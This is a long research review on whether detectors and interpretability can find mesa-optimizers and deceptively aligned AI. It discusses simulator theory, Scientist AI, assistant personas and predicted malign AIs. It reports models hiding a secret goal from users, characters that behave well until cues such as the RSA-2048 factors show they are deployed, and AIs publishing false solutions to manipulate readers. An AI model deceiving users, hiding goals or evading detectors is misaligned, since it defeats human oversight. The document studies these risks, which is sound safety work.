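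That 98% success rate comes from comparing pairs of models in which one is always bad. A developer who wants to certify a single model has no good model to compare it with, and must decide how large a shift is suspicious. Clymer and colleagues also built a vector that they hoped would make a model believe it was safe to misbehave. Adding this vector identified every bad model, but subtracting it worked equally well, so they concluded that it was acting as noise. A detector can therefore succeed for reasons its makers misunderstand, which makes it hard to predict where else it will work.

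In *mechanistic anomaly detection*, developers record what happens inside a model on inputs they trust, then flag inputs on which its internals look different. They do not need a description of the bad behaviour. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many versions of this method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained each of two language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The trusted examples were easy questions with names from Alice's group. The detectors then had to separate the two groups on harder questions with names that had not appeared in the trusted examples.

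No detector worked across all models and tasks. On arithmetic, the best detectors separated the groups almost perfectly in both models. On questions about city populations, the average AUROC was 0.909 for Mistral 7B but 0.494 for Llama 3.1 8B, which is no better than guessing. The detectors generally did worse where a model had learned the faulty behaviour less strongly. That does not explain every failure, because they also did badly on a sentiment task where the behaviour was strong.

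Johnston and colleagues also found that detectors based on activations tended to do well and badly on the same tasks and layers. The scores of one standard detector correlated at 0.97 and 0.99 with those of two others. These figures compare overall performance and do not show that the detectors missed the same inputs, but the researchers inferred that the detectors were drawing largely the same distinctions. Detectors that measured how changes to the activations would affect the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two types did not improve performance. Developers therefore cannot assume that adding detectors will bring the large gain they would get if the detectors' errors were independent.

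All these researchers knew the right answers because they had planted the behaviour themselves. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks reliable examples of the most important kind of deception, in which a model deliberately creates a false belief to achieve something. They discuss a model whose training rewarded it for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It might have been planning to deceive the monitor, or it might only have picked up a habit of harsher wording. To find out which, researchers would have to vary the model's situation and see whether its behaviour depends on what it believes about the monitor.

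The same difficulty applies to mesa-optimizers. If nobody knows whether the loan model was planning, it cannot be used to test a detector of planning either. Smith and colleagues see model organisms, which researchers deliberately cause to misbehave, as a promising source of examples. But they warn that it is no easier to establish what these models believe and want.

### Can interpretability be highly reliable?

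In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is on course to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He had once believed that interpretability could provide such safeguards, because an AI can fake its words more easily than its internal processes. He came to think that this argument held behavioural tests to a strict standard while overlooking equally basic problems with interpretability.

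One such problem is that networks can spread a concept over many neurons, and the tools that separate concepts introduce errors. Another is that it is hard to prove a negative, because researchers who find no circuit for deception may have missed it. Nanda asked whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could rule one out. He called his pessimism a forecast about future research, and made an exception for the case where large numbers of advanced AIs do the research.

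One commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest. They would then need to show what a smaller model does, rather than what the whole model doesn't do. Another commenter agreed in principle, but said that existing explanations covered only about 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they were meant to explain. Nanda answered that interpretability tools can carry over unwanted information in the exact values they reconstruct, even when researchers think they understand what those values represent. He also worried about what might emerge from a large number of heuristics that each make sense separately. He thought the proposal could plausibly help if it overcame these problems.

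Another reply was that training puts pressure mainly on what a model says. Companies work hard to make a chatbot sound friendly, so its internals may be a more reliable guide than its words. This supports using interpretability alongside behavioural tests, but does not show that interpretability finds everything. A third commenter thought that an almost-aligned AI will either help people align its successors or deceive them, so researchers need only find out whether the level of deception is rising or falling. That may be easier than showing that a model contains no optimizer, but the detection-only rule requires showing this, and a model with a little optimization in it would still fail.

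Nanda recommended combining imperfect defences. Interpretability adds most to such a combination if it catches cases that other methods miss. This is the independence assumption again, and developers would have to test it. Later in 2025, Nanda wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team was giving up the aim of understanding models completely and would instead work on safety problems where it could check its methods on current models.

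Some researchers remain more hopeful. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that neural networks are designed by people and are closed, deterministic systems, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things. ARC is still looking for a general theory. Its new goal for 2025, described in *Competing with sampling*, is to understand a network's outputs better than one could by running the network on random inputs. This matters for showing that a behaviour is absent, because random inputs are unlikely to reveal a very rare one. ARC hopes eventually to describe the algorithms inside a model as it trains and to flag deceptive alignment. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that an explanation would have to include any scheming even when it does not affect the model's training performance, without wasting effort on all the other details that don't affect it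 either. In a later comment there, a researcher who had returned to ARC said that it had much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than a year before, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

Research as of 2026 does not settle the dispute. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey many methods but say it is unclear whether current ones are suitable and sufficient for the important failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability. For a developer who follows the detection-only rule, false confidence is the most serious of these risks, because the rule permits deployment whenever the detector finds nothing.

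### Testing before a model can hide

Developers might avoid the circular problem with deceptive models by starting their checks early in training, when the model is still too weak to deceive anyone. In Hubinger's *precursor checking*, developers look for something that must be present before deception can arise, and make sure that it never appears. His example in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* is how far ahead a model plans, since he hoped a short horizon would rule out deception.

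Optimization could be another precursor, since a deceptively aligned model is by definition a mesa-optimizer. If developers applied the detection-only rule from the start of training and always stopped a run as soon as a search appeared, they would not need a tool that works on deceptive models.

Checking for a precursor rules out deception only if deception cannot arise without it. Hubinger notes that a model with a short horizon might cooperate with future versions of itself, and so behave as if it had a long one. A check for search has a similar gap, because some of Demski's mesa-controllers do not search. To close it, developers would have to show that deception is impossible without search.

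Passing a check early in training certifies only the model at that stage. Part of the Sokoban network's planning mechanism formed very early, but if Hanna and Ameisen are right that language models learn to plan one task at a time, new forms of planning could keep appearing much later. Developers would therefore have to repeat the check throughout training, and each repetition could raise a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 20 independent checks, only 36% of the training runs that never produced a mesa-optimizer would pass every check. In practice, the checks would probably tend to make the same errors on successive versions of a model. Developers would then reject fewer good runs, but the checks would also tend to miss the same mesa-optimizers each time.

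## Why a generative model changes the argument

A pass from a detector is most trustworthy when few training runs produce mesa-optimizers. Murphy was thinking of generative models when he suggested that detection alone might be enough to make an AI safe. Mesa-optimizers may be rare among these models, because predicting what comes next does not require a model to prefer one outcome to another.

### Likelihood instead of optimality

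Let *x* be a possible continuation of a text and *c* the condition that the prompt sets. A perfect generative model samples *x* from the conditional distribution

$$P(x\mid c)=\frac{P(x,c)}{P(c)}$$

where *P* is the distribution it has learned from its data. An optimizer with a utility function *U* instead outputs

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\,U(x)$$

The request for paperclips in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* shows the difference. Suppose that the text could continue in only three ways:

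| Continuation | Probability given the prompt | Paperclips obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody buys a few boxes in a shop | About 95% | 1,000 |
| Somebody places a bulk order with a factory | About 5% | 1 million |
| Somebody takes over the world's steel industry | One in a billion | 10<sup>15</sup> |

The generative model describes the shop about 19 times out of 20 and the steel industry about once in a billion. An optimizer whose utility is the number of paperclips always returns the steel industry, because its utility doesn't depend on likelihood.

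A more demanding prompt weakens this protection. If the prompt adds that the person ended up with over a billion paperclips, only the third continuation fits, so the model produces it every time. In general, sampling from *P*(*x* | *U*(*x*) ≥ *t*) comes closer to maximizing *U* as the threshold *t* rises.

Real prompts allow more interpretations. A text about a billion paperclips might be a joke or a story, either of which is more likely than a true report. Jozdien makes a similar point with a time-travel example from fiction. Someone arranges to receive a note from their future self, and resolves to alter the note before sending it back unless it contains the right password. The plan is meant to make a note with the password the only consistent outcome, but a note that just says "Do not mess with time" may be consistent too, and simpler. Similarly, a prompt that introduces a complete solution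 to a famous problem may produce a wrong solution, because that is what usually follows such an introduction.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues describe conditioning as inference about hidden facts. If a prompt includes a report that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him may infer that he went home to his family, but a model with the added information that he grew up in the Bay Area may infer an earthquake instead. The prompt writer therefore chooses the observation but not the world that the model infers from it, and a model with more information can infer a different world from the same prompt.

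### Useful models without goals of their own

The main reason to doubt availability was that difficult work seems to need a system that chooses actions for their outcomes. A generative model could do such work without being that kind of system, because it can predict a person who chooses actions that way. Jozdien's most ambitious proposal is to simulate a superhuman alignment researcher and read what the researcher writes. Weaker models could criticize proposals or expand a draft into a full post.

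Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues similarly want to get the results of long research projects by having a model predict worlds in which people carry them out. To be safe, the model would have to predict only humans, not other AIs, which limits the method to what some conceivable group of people could achieve, such as very capable people working for five years under perfect conditions. Availability therefore improves for research up to roughly that level. The predicted people would do the planning, and planning inside a simulacrum has its own dangers.

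One commenter on Jozdien's post wondered whether similar prompts for a superhuman researcher would produce similar advice. The commenter also warned against assuming that such a character would behave like a human, since the context would be very new to the model. Jozdien replied that larger language models seemed to depend less on a prompt's exact wording, though this was based on limited experience with GPT-3.

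A model that only predicts has no mesa-objective for developers to identify, but they still have to know that it is such a model. According to Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, someone who knows only that developers trained a model on a prediction task cannot safely do anything with it, because it could behave arbitrarily on unfamiliar inputs. If the model passes the detector, developers can rule out mesa-optimization as the explanation for its good predictions. But a collection of heuristics that fits the training text could also pass, and then fail on a prompt about a world unlike any in that text.

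Reliable detection is also easier if mesa-optimizers are rare among predictors, so the case for generative models depends heavily on whether training a model to predict produces them.

### Does training to predict produce optimizers?

Jozdien's post builds on *simulator theory*, which the pseudonymous researcher Janus developed. In this view, a language model is more like the laws of physics than like anything they govern. The same laws apply to a chess player and a falling rock, and they do not share the player's aims. Similarly, a language model can continue a story from the side of the villain or the detective, and its training does not favour either.

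Several features of the training support this view. In ordinary pre-training, people have already written the text, so the model cannot make a prediction come true by influencing what follows. The loss also penalizes a model that shades its predictions towards what it would like to happen. Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". A model that assigns "yes" a probability of 60% instead of 50% increases its average loss on that word by

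$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4}\approx0.020$$

If it assigns 51%, the increase is only about 0.0002. Training therefore penalizes large biases heavily but small ones very little, and it does not penalize a deceptively aligned model that predicts honestly until training ends.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues think that prediction is the easiest inner alignment problem they know of, because the objective is simple. A deceptive model has an advantage when the intended goal is complicated, since it can store a simpler goal and infer what its trainers want. A model that already knows the world well needs little extra information to represent the goal of predicting the next token, but much more to represent the goal of satisfying human preferences. Next-token training also doesn't directly reward long-term aims, and at first it gives the model little reason to learn about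 its own situation. However, a predictor must also represent how events in the world end up in its data, and a deceptive model might save space by inferring this only when needed. On balance, they consider pre-training relatively unlikely to produce deceptive agents, and hope that interpretability can provide the remaining assurance.

The opposite argument starts from the fact that nobody knows how to train a network simply to have an accurate model of the world. Developers train it to predict something that depends on the world, such as the next word or the next frame of a video, and training keeps whatever computation helps. Suppose the training text includes a puzzle book with mazes followed by their solutions. A network that can search for a path will predict the solutions better than one that has learned only what solutions usually look like. Search also helps predict chess games and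 business plans.

A general reasoner might also be more compact than a detailed model of the world, because it can work out the details when it needs them. It could have almost any goal and still predict well during training, so there are many such reasoners that training could find. But working out the details takes computation, and a language model has a fixed number of layers for each token. That limit favours stored knowledge, and *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* makes the same argument for networks in general.

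In 2022, Murphy found it somewhat hopeful that language models had become very large without seeming to develop anything like agency, though they were still far from simulating the world in detail. Jozdien agreed that language models have a strong bias against agency, but thought larger ones might become optimizers if that improved their performance past a certain scale, or if developers pushed them that way with reinforcement learning. Later experiments did find planning in language models, but it only helped to choose the words of a text, so they don't settle the question.

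Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues expect a good predictor to be a mesa-optimizer in some capacity, because it cannot model everything in equal detail and so has to manage its own computation. If they are right, a detector that flags any kind of search would reject every competent predictor, and availability would fail for generative models too.

### Searching for a prediction or for an effect

The definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization* does not restrict what the search selects for. In a predictor, this could be several very different things:

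| What the network compares | What it selects for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of the prompt | Probability | Whether Hubinger moved for his family or because of an earthquake |
| Solutions to a problem in the text | Whether they solve the problem | The path through a printed maze |
| Ways to use its own computation | Accuracy of the prediction | Whether to model a speaker or the weather in more detail |
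| Possible outputs | What happens after somebody reads them | The wording that will make a reader buy paperclips |

A network uses its answers as a means to change the world only if it compares possible outputs by their effects. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues count a model as purely predictive if it makes the best prediction it can at each step and does not choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. Such a model would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would do this.

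Managing computation is less clearly harmless than solving a maze. To handle a hard subproblem, a predictor might search through algorithms and run one that pursues a harmful goal. A pure predictor would have no reason to avoid this, unlike an agent with good goals. A predictor might also come to treat the outside world as one more resource for making predictions, and it would then be choosing outputs for their effects.

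Researchers could test for this with the kind of intervention they use on maze networks. They would alter the model's representation of what a reader will do with its answer and leave everything else unchanged. A pure predictor should give the same answer, but a model that selects outputs by their effects might give a different one. The test can raise a false alarm if the reader's reaction is part of what the model has to predict, as with a forecast that moves a share price. It can also miss a deceptive model that selects outputs by their effects only after deployment.

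Such a detector would identify only part of the objective. For a generative model, developers need to know whether a search selects outputs by their effects on the world, but not which effects it selects for, because a pure predictor should not select for any.

### Myopia, non-agency and the buffer zone

Developers also have to keep a predictor from turning into an optimizer during training. Jozdien's post addresses this using Hubinger's idea of an *acceptability predicate*, a feature of a model's internal workings that guarantees some deeper property, such as the absence of deception. Developers would check for it throughout training, as in precursor checking.

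Every model with the property must be safe, and the check must correctly recognize the property in safe models. Training must start with a safe model. It must also never reach a deceptive one, which requires a *buffer zone* of models that have lost the property but are not yet dangerous. If developers check every thousand steps, crossing the zone must take more than a thousand steps. Training must also lead models in the zone back to acceptable ones. A wider zone gives more protection but excludes more harmless models, possibly including the most capable ones.

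Jozdien considered using smaller generative models as a safe starting point for larger ones. Jozdien assumed that models like GPT-3 are not deceptive optimizers, so a larger model that stays close to such a model should be less likely to become a deceptive optimizer. But models of different sizes may work in different ways, and starting from the smaller model could then limit the larger one.

One property Jozdien examined is myopia. As long as a model is myopic, training should favour a generative model over a deceptive optimizer, because deception brings benefits only later. A model that lost its myopia might still be a predictor, which would provide the buffer. To show that such a model is conceivable, Jozdien imagined one trained to predict several tokens together, which does so by running a version of ordinary prediction that takes an enormous amount of computation. A vocabulary of 50,000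 tokens allows about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> sequences of five, so a real model would need shortcuts. Jozdien expected training to produce a mesa-optimizer in practice. Murphy found this overconfident, because the case for expecting mesa-optimizers was mostly theoretical at the time. Jozdien replied that the claim was about future models with much harder tasks, and on reflection held it less firmly.

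Another of Jozdien's examples shows that the buffer around myopia may not exist. Some early training text happens to reward writing about bananas, and the model becomes an optimizer for producing the word "bananas". It is myopic, so it passes the myopia check. If it stops being myopic before the text changes, it already has the wrong goal and could recognize at once that deception would protect it. A detector for mesa-optimizers would have flagged the model while it was still myopic.

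This favours non-agency, the other property that Jozdien examined. The post counts any ability to optimize as agency, so requiring non-agency would also exclude predictors that search for the solution to a maze. A narrower definition of agency would exclude only models that choose outputs for the effects those outputs would have.

The buffer problem also applies to keeping a model non-agentic. Suppose a model becomes an agent for a few training steps and, before training removes its goal, encodes a deceptive character with the same goal in its model of the world. Training then turns the model back into a predictor. A detector that examines only the finished model finds no mesa-optimizer, but a later prompt may bring out the character, which might know a good deal about the real world.

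Murphy called this possibility alarming and suggested that developers might have to check continuously, or nearly so, during training that the model was not an agent. Jozdien agreed that strong and constant pressure against agency was needed, but was not very worried about this scenario. The model would have to be deceptive during the brief time it was an agent. It could not edit its own weights, so it would have to steer its training through its outputs and succeed within a few steps. The rest of training might make it forget the character. A simulation might also contain real agents only where the text is directly following them.

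The character could survive if it improved the model's predictions, or if it shared weights with parts of the model that did. But on fixed text, an agent could steer its training only by predicting some tokens differently than it otherwise would, which should usually raise the loss. Jozdien therefore proposed returning to an earlier state of the model after a series of unexpected increases in the loss. Developers could do the same when a detector raises an alarm, so that a false alarm would lose them only a few training steps instead of a whole run. But training would then tend to keep changes that the detector misses.

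### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system meant to be non-agentic from the start. It generates causal theories that might explain its data and uses them to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. Unlike a language model, it is meant to model the world itself and not only what people write. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. The design limits the first two and leaves intelligence free to grow. The 2025 paper argues that removing any one of the three would be enough, so limiting two provides a margin of safety.

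LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, contrasts this with how companies train assistants. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, training a model to please people teaches it to take the consequences of its outputs into account, which can lead to flattery and to goals nobody intended. The Predictor, the central component of Scientist AI, receives no such training.

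LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains two choices that are supposed to keep the Predictor free of goals. One is to distinguish claims from facts in the training data. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company states that its product is safe. The data record only that the company said so on a certain date, and the Predictor must judge from all the evidence whether the statement is true. This way, the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them and absorbing their aims.

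The other choice is *consequence invariance*, which means that training never rewards an answer for its effects. This removes the incentive to search for outputs based on their effects, but still allows the model to search for good explanations.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio's team argues formally that this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. A separate guardrail withholds any answer that the system rates as too risky, so the Predictor could cause serious harm only by underestimating the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. The team assumes that such coordinated underestimates are rare among the networks training might start from, and that training does not directly reward them. Under these and other assumptions about how training proceeds, they prove that there is only a small probability of ending up with a Predictor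 that causes more than a chosen amount of harm.

The safety argument depends on hidden goals being rare. Suppose that a harmful plan requires the Predictor to underestimate the danger in 20 separate answers, and that it does so by chance in one answer out of ten. If these errors are independent, the probability of making all 20 is 10<sup>−20</sup>. But a hidden goal could cause all 20 errors together, so the probability would be roughly the probability that the Predictor has such a goal.

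Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. Their rarity alone does not show that training will avoid them. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among networks with random weights, yet training finds them because it rewards accuracy. So the argument also depends on the claim that nothing in training favours coordinated dishonesty. Consequence invariance removes one obvious pressure towards it, but if planning improves predictions, training may still build much of the machinery that a hidden goal would need.

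*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that proving anything about the safety of neural networks is difficult, and that most attempts at safety by design either avoid them or make assumptions far removed from how developers train the strongest models. The long-term plan for Scientist AI is to train it from scratch to approximate Bayesian reasoning. The formal argument therefore doesn't show that existing language models are safe, and a company would have to adopt a different, less proven training method to benefit from it.

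Even if the assumptions hold, the argument covers only hidden goals in the Predictor. LawZero says the argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on top of the Predictor, though it is researching these systems. *AI Safety* therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a wider set of controls. For example, if an agent proposed installing a software patch, the Predictor could estimate the consequences, and other, partly independent controls could supplement its assessment.

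A strict test for search, one that flags every comparison of candidates, would probably flag Scientist AI, which generates candidate theories and weights them by how well they explain the data. It would do so even though the system's designers set out to make it non-agentic. A detector that looked only for outputs chosen for their effects might not flag it. The proof has to assume that the trained Predictor has no hidden goal coordinating its answers, and developers could also use this narrower detector to check that assumption.

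## Optimizers simulated by a model that is not one

People plan, and much of what they write records or results from their plans. A model that predicts this text well therefore has to represent planning, even if it has no goal of its own. Under the detection-only rule, this can cause false alarms, because the detector may reject a harmless predictor after finding a plan that belongs to someone in the text. The rule can also miss harm, because a model that rightly passes can still write out a harmful character's plans.

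A character's aims can be very different from anything the model's training rewards. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) illustrates this with a story about a hero. Such stories usually have enemies, so a model that predicts the text well will probably add some, even though this harms the hero. The paper also adopts the *prediction orthogonality hypothesis* (Janus, 2022), which states that a model trained to predict can simulate agents that pursue any objective with any degree of skill.

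### The master and the beginner

In a certain chess position, White can win a pawn at once, or give up a rook and force checkmate a few moves later. Developers ask a language model to continue two commentaries that stop at this position, one by a master on his own game and one by a beginner on hers. To continue the master's commentary, the model has to find the rook sacrifice, perhaps by comparing several moves and working out where each one leads. For the beginner's, it may run the same comparison but favour the move that looks best to someone who counts pieces and thinks one move ahead.

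Suppose that 90% of masters would sacrifice the rook here and 10% would take the pawn, while for beginners the figures are the other way round. A model that predicts these percentages has an average loss of about 0.33 on the move in either text. A model that always tried to win might give the sacrifice 90% in both texts. Its average loss on the beginner's move would then be

$$-0.1\ln 0.9-0.9\ln 0.1\approx 2.08$$

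Training therefore pushes the model to judge moves by the standards of the player in the text.

A detector for search would probably flag the model on the master's commentary, and perhaps on the beginner's too. The flag would be correct under the strict definition of an optimizer, but it would not be evidence that the model itself is trying to win at chess or do anything else.

Researchers could test whether the objective belongs to the model or to a player it simulates by checking whether the objective changes with the prompt. They could locate the activations that evaluate moves for the chess master and paste them into the run on the beginner's text. If the model now predicts that the beginner will sacrifice her rook, it evaluates moves separately for each player. The model could still have a lasting goal behind both evaluations, such as pleasing its users.

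The test for outputs chosen for their effects applies here too, but researchers would have to distinguish the master's readers from the user who typed the prompt. The master may be writing to impress his readers, so a good prediction has to take them into account. But if the predicted move changes when the user seems about to bet money on it, the model may be selecting its output for effects outside the text. The two kinds of reader may be hard to separate in practice, because all of a language model's information about its user also comes from text.

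Researchers could also look for the objective in text that depicts no planner. One of Bereska and Gavves's prompts asks for a description of a tranquil forest with a stream. If the same evaluation influences this description, chess moves and business letters, it can't be attributed to any of the characters. However, people usually write such descriptions for a purpose, so the model may be representing the author.

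Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues suggest comparing a model's behaviour with that of people. They list signs of agency, such as wanting money or resisting a change of goal, and note that a model predicting an agent will show these signs too. But if it shows them much more strongly than humans do, it is probably not just predicting a human. In the chess example, it would be suspicious if the beginner kept finding the master's moves. The researchers warn that a deceptive model could still pass these tests.

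### Personas inside AI assistants

Research on *personas*, the characters that language models learn to simulate, bears on whether anyone can separate the character from the model in real systems. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that further training refines one of them, the Assistant, which answers users. They consider it reasonable to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals even if it would be a mistake to attribute them to the network, just as a reader can discuss what a character in a novel wants.

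Part of their evidence comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming tasks, and it then also expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain that somebody who puts vulnerabilities into code unasked is more likely to be malicious, so training on these examples makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. If the user asks for insecure code, writing it no longer implies malice, and training on the same code does not make the model broadly misaligned.

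Researchers have also found traces of these characters inside the networks. Wang and colleagues studied versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment and found a "toxic persona" feature that they could use to strengthen or suppress the bad behaviour. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the original training text. Anthropic's *persona vectors* are similar patterns of activity that control a network's character traits. Chen and colleagues found them for traits including "evil" and sycophancy, and showed that the same vectors were involved whether a prompt or further training had changed the model's character.

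These results are encouraging for research on models' internals. If a network represents a deceptive Assistant much as it represents a deceptive person in a novel, researchers can use novels to learn what deception looks like inside the network. Marks and colleagues expect this to keep such research feasible. They add that the evidence may be skewed, since features carried over from the network's original training could be easier to interpret than those it learned later.

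The same results make it harder to separate the character from the model. A feature for malice can be active because the model is quoting a villain or because the Assistant has become one, so developers cannot tell from this feature alone whose malice it represents. They would also have to find out how the network attaches a trait to a particular speaker.

Nor do the results show whether all of an AI assistant's goals belong to its characters. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities, which would have different consequences for the detection-only rule:

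| View of the model | Where the goals are | Consequence for the detection-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only in the characters, which the model runs like a neutral simulation | A model can rightly pass while its Assistant has dangerous goals |
| Router | Partly in a simple mechanism that chooses which character appears | Checks on each character miss this goal, but a detector may find the mechanism if it compares characters |
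| Shoggoth (an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask) | In the model itself | The detector should flag the model even if the Assistant seems harmless |
| Actor | In a second, human-like character who plays the Assistant | A detector that ignores the goals of characters misses the one that matters |
| Narrative | In the direction of the story, such as a helpful assistant who slowly becomes corrupt | No character plans the change, so there may be no plan to find beforehand |

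The router shows how a system could acquire a goal that none of its characters has. If developers train an assistant to keep users talking, the model could learn to try out characters and keep whichever one a user finds most engaging. The system as a whole would then pursue the user's attention, even if none of the characters wanted it.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their observations so far do not decide between these views. Outside conversations, models trained as assistants usually behave like ordinary predictors. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a programming file and continued the file instead of writing a poem. This counts against the strongest version of the shoggoth view, in which the model pursues its own goals everywhere.

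Another experiment suggests the opposite. The researchers wrote a message in which a user says a coin flip will decide the assistant's task. Heads means calculating the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, and with heads and tails swapped, it generally favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. Before its training as an assistant, the model gave each result a probability of about 50%.

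This comes close to testing for an objective in text that depicts no planner, since nobody in the message chooses how the coin lands. The Assistant's preferences seem to affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. The model may be steering towards tasks it prefers, or it may just have learned in later training that tasks are usually harmless. A detector for search might miss the effect either way, because a model can favor one word over another without comparing plans.

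### Characters that deceive

Even if developers could always distinguish the model from the characters it simulates, a character could still be dangerous. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and started its private reasoning with a remark they had written about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued by saying that the goal was to make paperclips, reasoned about how to hide this, and gave the user an ordinary answer. The researchers find it extremely implausible that training had given the model this goal, which is a stock example in stories about AI takeovers. They think the model chose a plausible secret for an AI character. If so, a detector that found no paperclip maximizer in the network would be accurate, even though the character was already deceiving the user.

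*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* considers a more capable kind of deceptive character that cares about the world outside its simulation. People sometimes wonder whether they live in a simulation and what the real world might be like, so a simulated person could too. Such a character could behave perfectly until it had evidence that its words would reach real people. The evidence could be the factors of RSA-2048, a huge published number. The factors are easy to check but extremely hard to find, so a simulation could not simply make them up.

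Developers could try to trick the character by writing in the prompt that the character knows the factors. Jozdien objects that a character who can be wrong about this may have poor judgement about other things too, and that the character could use many other checks. Tests with a fake opportunity to do harm might also fail if the character waits for something that matters in the real world, such as a request to design an AI. Jozdien is more hopeful about adding an inspection to the simulated world, such as a company there examining the character with advanced interpretability tools. But the model would be predicting the results of that inspection, so the inspection would help only if the model predicted that the tools would work.

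The prompt could also describe somebody who does not believe in simulations, or who does not let such ideas affect their actions. Each added detail makes the described world less likely, and so takes the model further from its training data.

A very unlikely prompt can make even an honest character suspect that it is in a simulation. In an example from Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, someone runs a company by having a model simulate an interview with a successful chief executive such as Bill Gates. The simulated Gates may notice that his answers are being used to run a company and conclude that he is in a simulation, and nobody knows how he would behave after that.

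### When the model predicts another AI

A model may also produce a harmful character when the prompt does not mention one. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "The future of AI", and the model wrote a short article and credited it at the end to "an AI writer". OpenAI had trained this version to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to present itself as an AI. When the prompt asked for the author at the start of the article, the model answered "Sophia". The result still suggests that a model asked for good work may predict what an AI would write.

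This becomes more likely as AIs improve. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. The same could happen with research. Consider a prompt, dated one year from now, that introduces a complete solution to the alignment problem. People are very unlikely to find one by then, so the model might assign a higher probability to a misaligned AI having published a false solution to manipulate its readers. The model would then try to write that false solution.

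A model that simulates a malign superintelligence can be dangerous even if the model itself is not superintelligent. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues point out that nobody should trust a human researcher who was doing their best to imitate one. The model can simulate such an AI even if its training data contains no text from one, as long as the model assigns some probability to one existing.

Let *m* be the probability, according to the model, that a malign superintelligence already exists. Assume that this AI could fake anything the developers might put in a prompt. Let *h* be the probability that people produce the requested text if there is no such AI. The probability that the model predicts the AI's text is then

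$$\frac{m}{m+(1-m)h}$$

If *m* is one in a million, the result depends on how much the prompt asks for:

| What the prompt introduces | Probability that people produce it (*h*) | Probability that the model predicts the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A solid research paper | 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| A major breakthrough | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| A complete solution within a year | 1 in 10 million | 91% |

These figures are only illustrative, but they show why prompts that elicit better work can be less safe. A detector cannot prevent this, because the network may only be inferring who wrote a text.

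Most of the remedies in *Conditioning Predictive Models* are meant to make the human explanation more likely. The prompt could describe a disaster that stops AI development, such as a solar flare, the destruction of computer chip factories or a nuclear war, but leaves AI safety researchers alive to continue their work. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in a thousand to the war, and one in ten to the survivors solving the problem over several decades. Then *h* is one in 10,000, and the probability that the model predicts the AI falls from 91% to about 1%.

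But the developers do not know the model's probabilities. If the model assigns the war a probability of one in ten million, *h* is only one in 100 million, and the probability of predicting the AI rises to 99%. A disaster in the prompt can also prevent only AIs that do not exist yet, so it does not help if the model predicts that an AI is already in control.

Developers could lower *m* itself by training the model only on text from a time when a superintelligence was much less plausible, but Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues warn that this would mean discarding a lot of useful data. If developers used all the data and only asked about the past, the training data would include evidence that the events in the prompt had not happened, and the model might continue the prompt as if it were fiction or as if somebody had manipulated the past. Removing AI-written text from the training data might teach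 the model never to predict an AI's text, but a few missed documents could prevent this, and a malign AI could also get people to write what it wanted.

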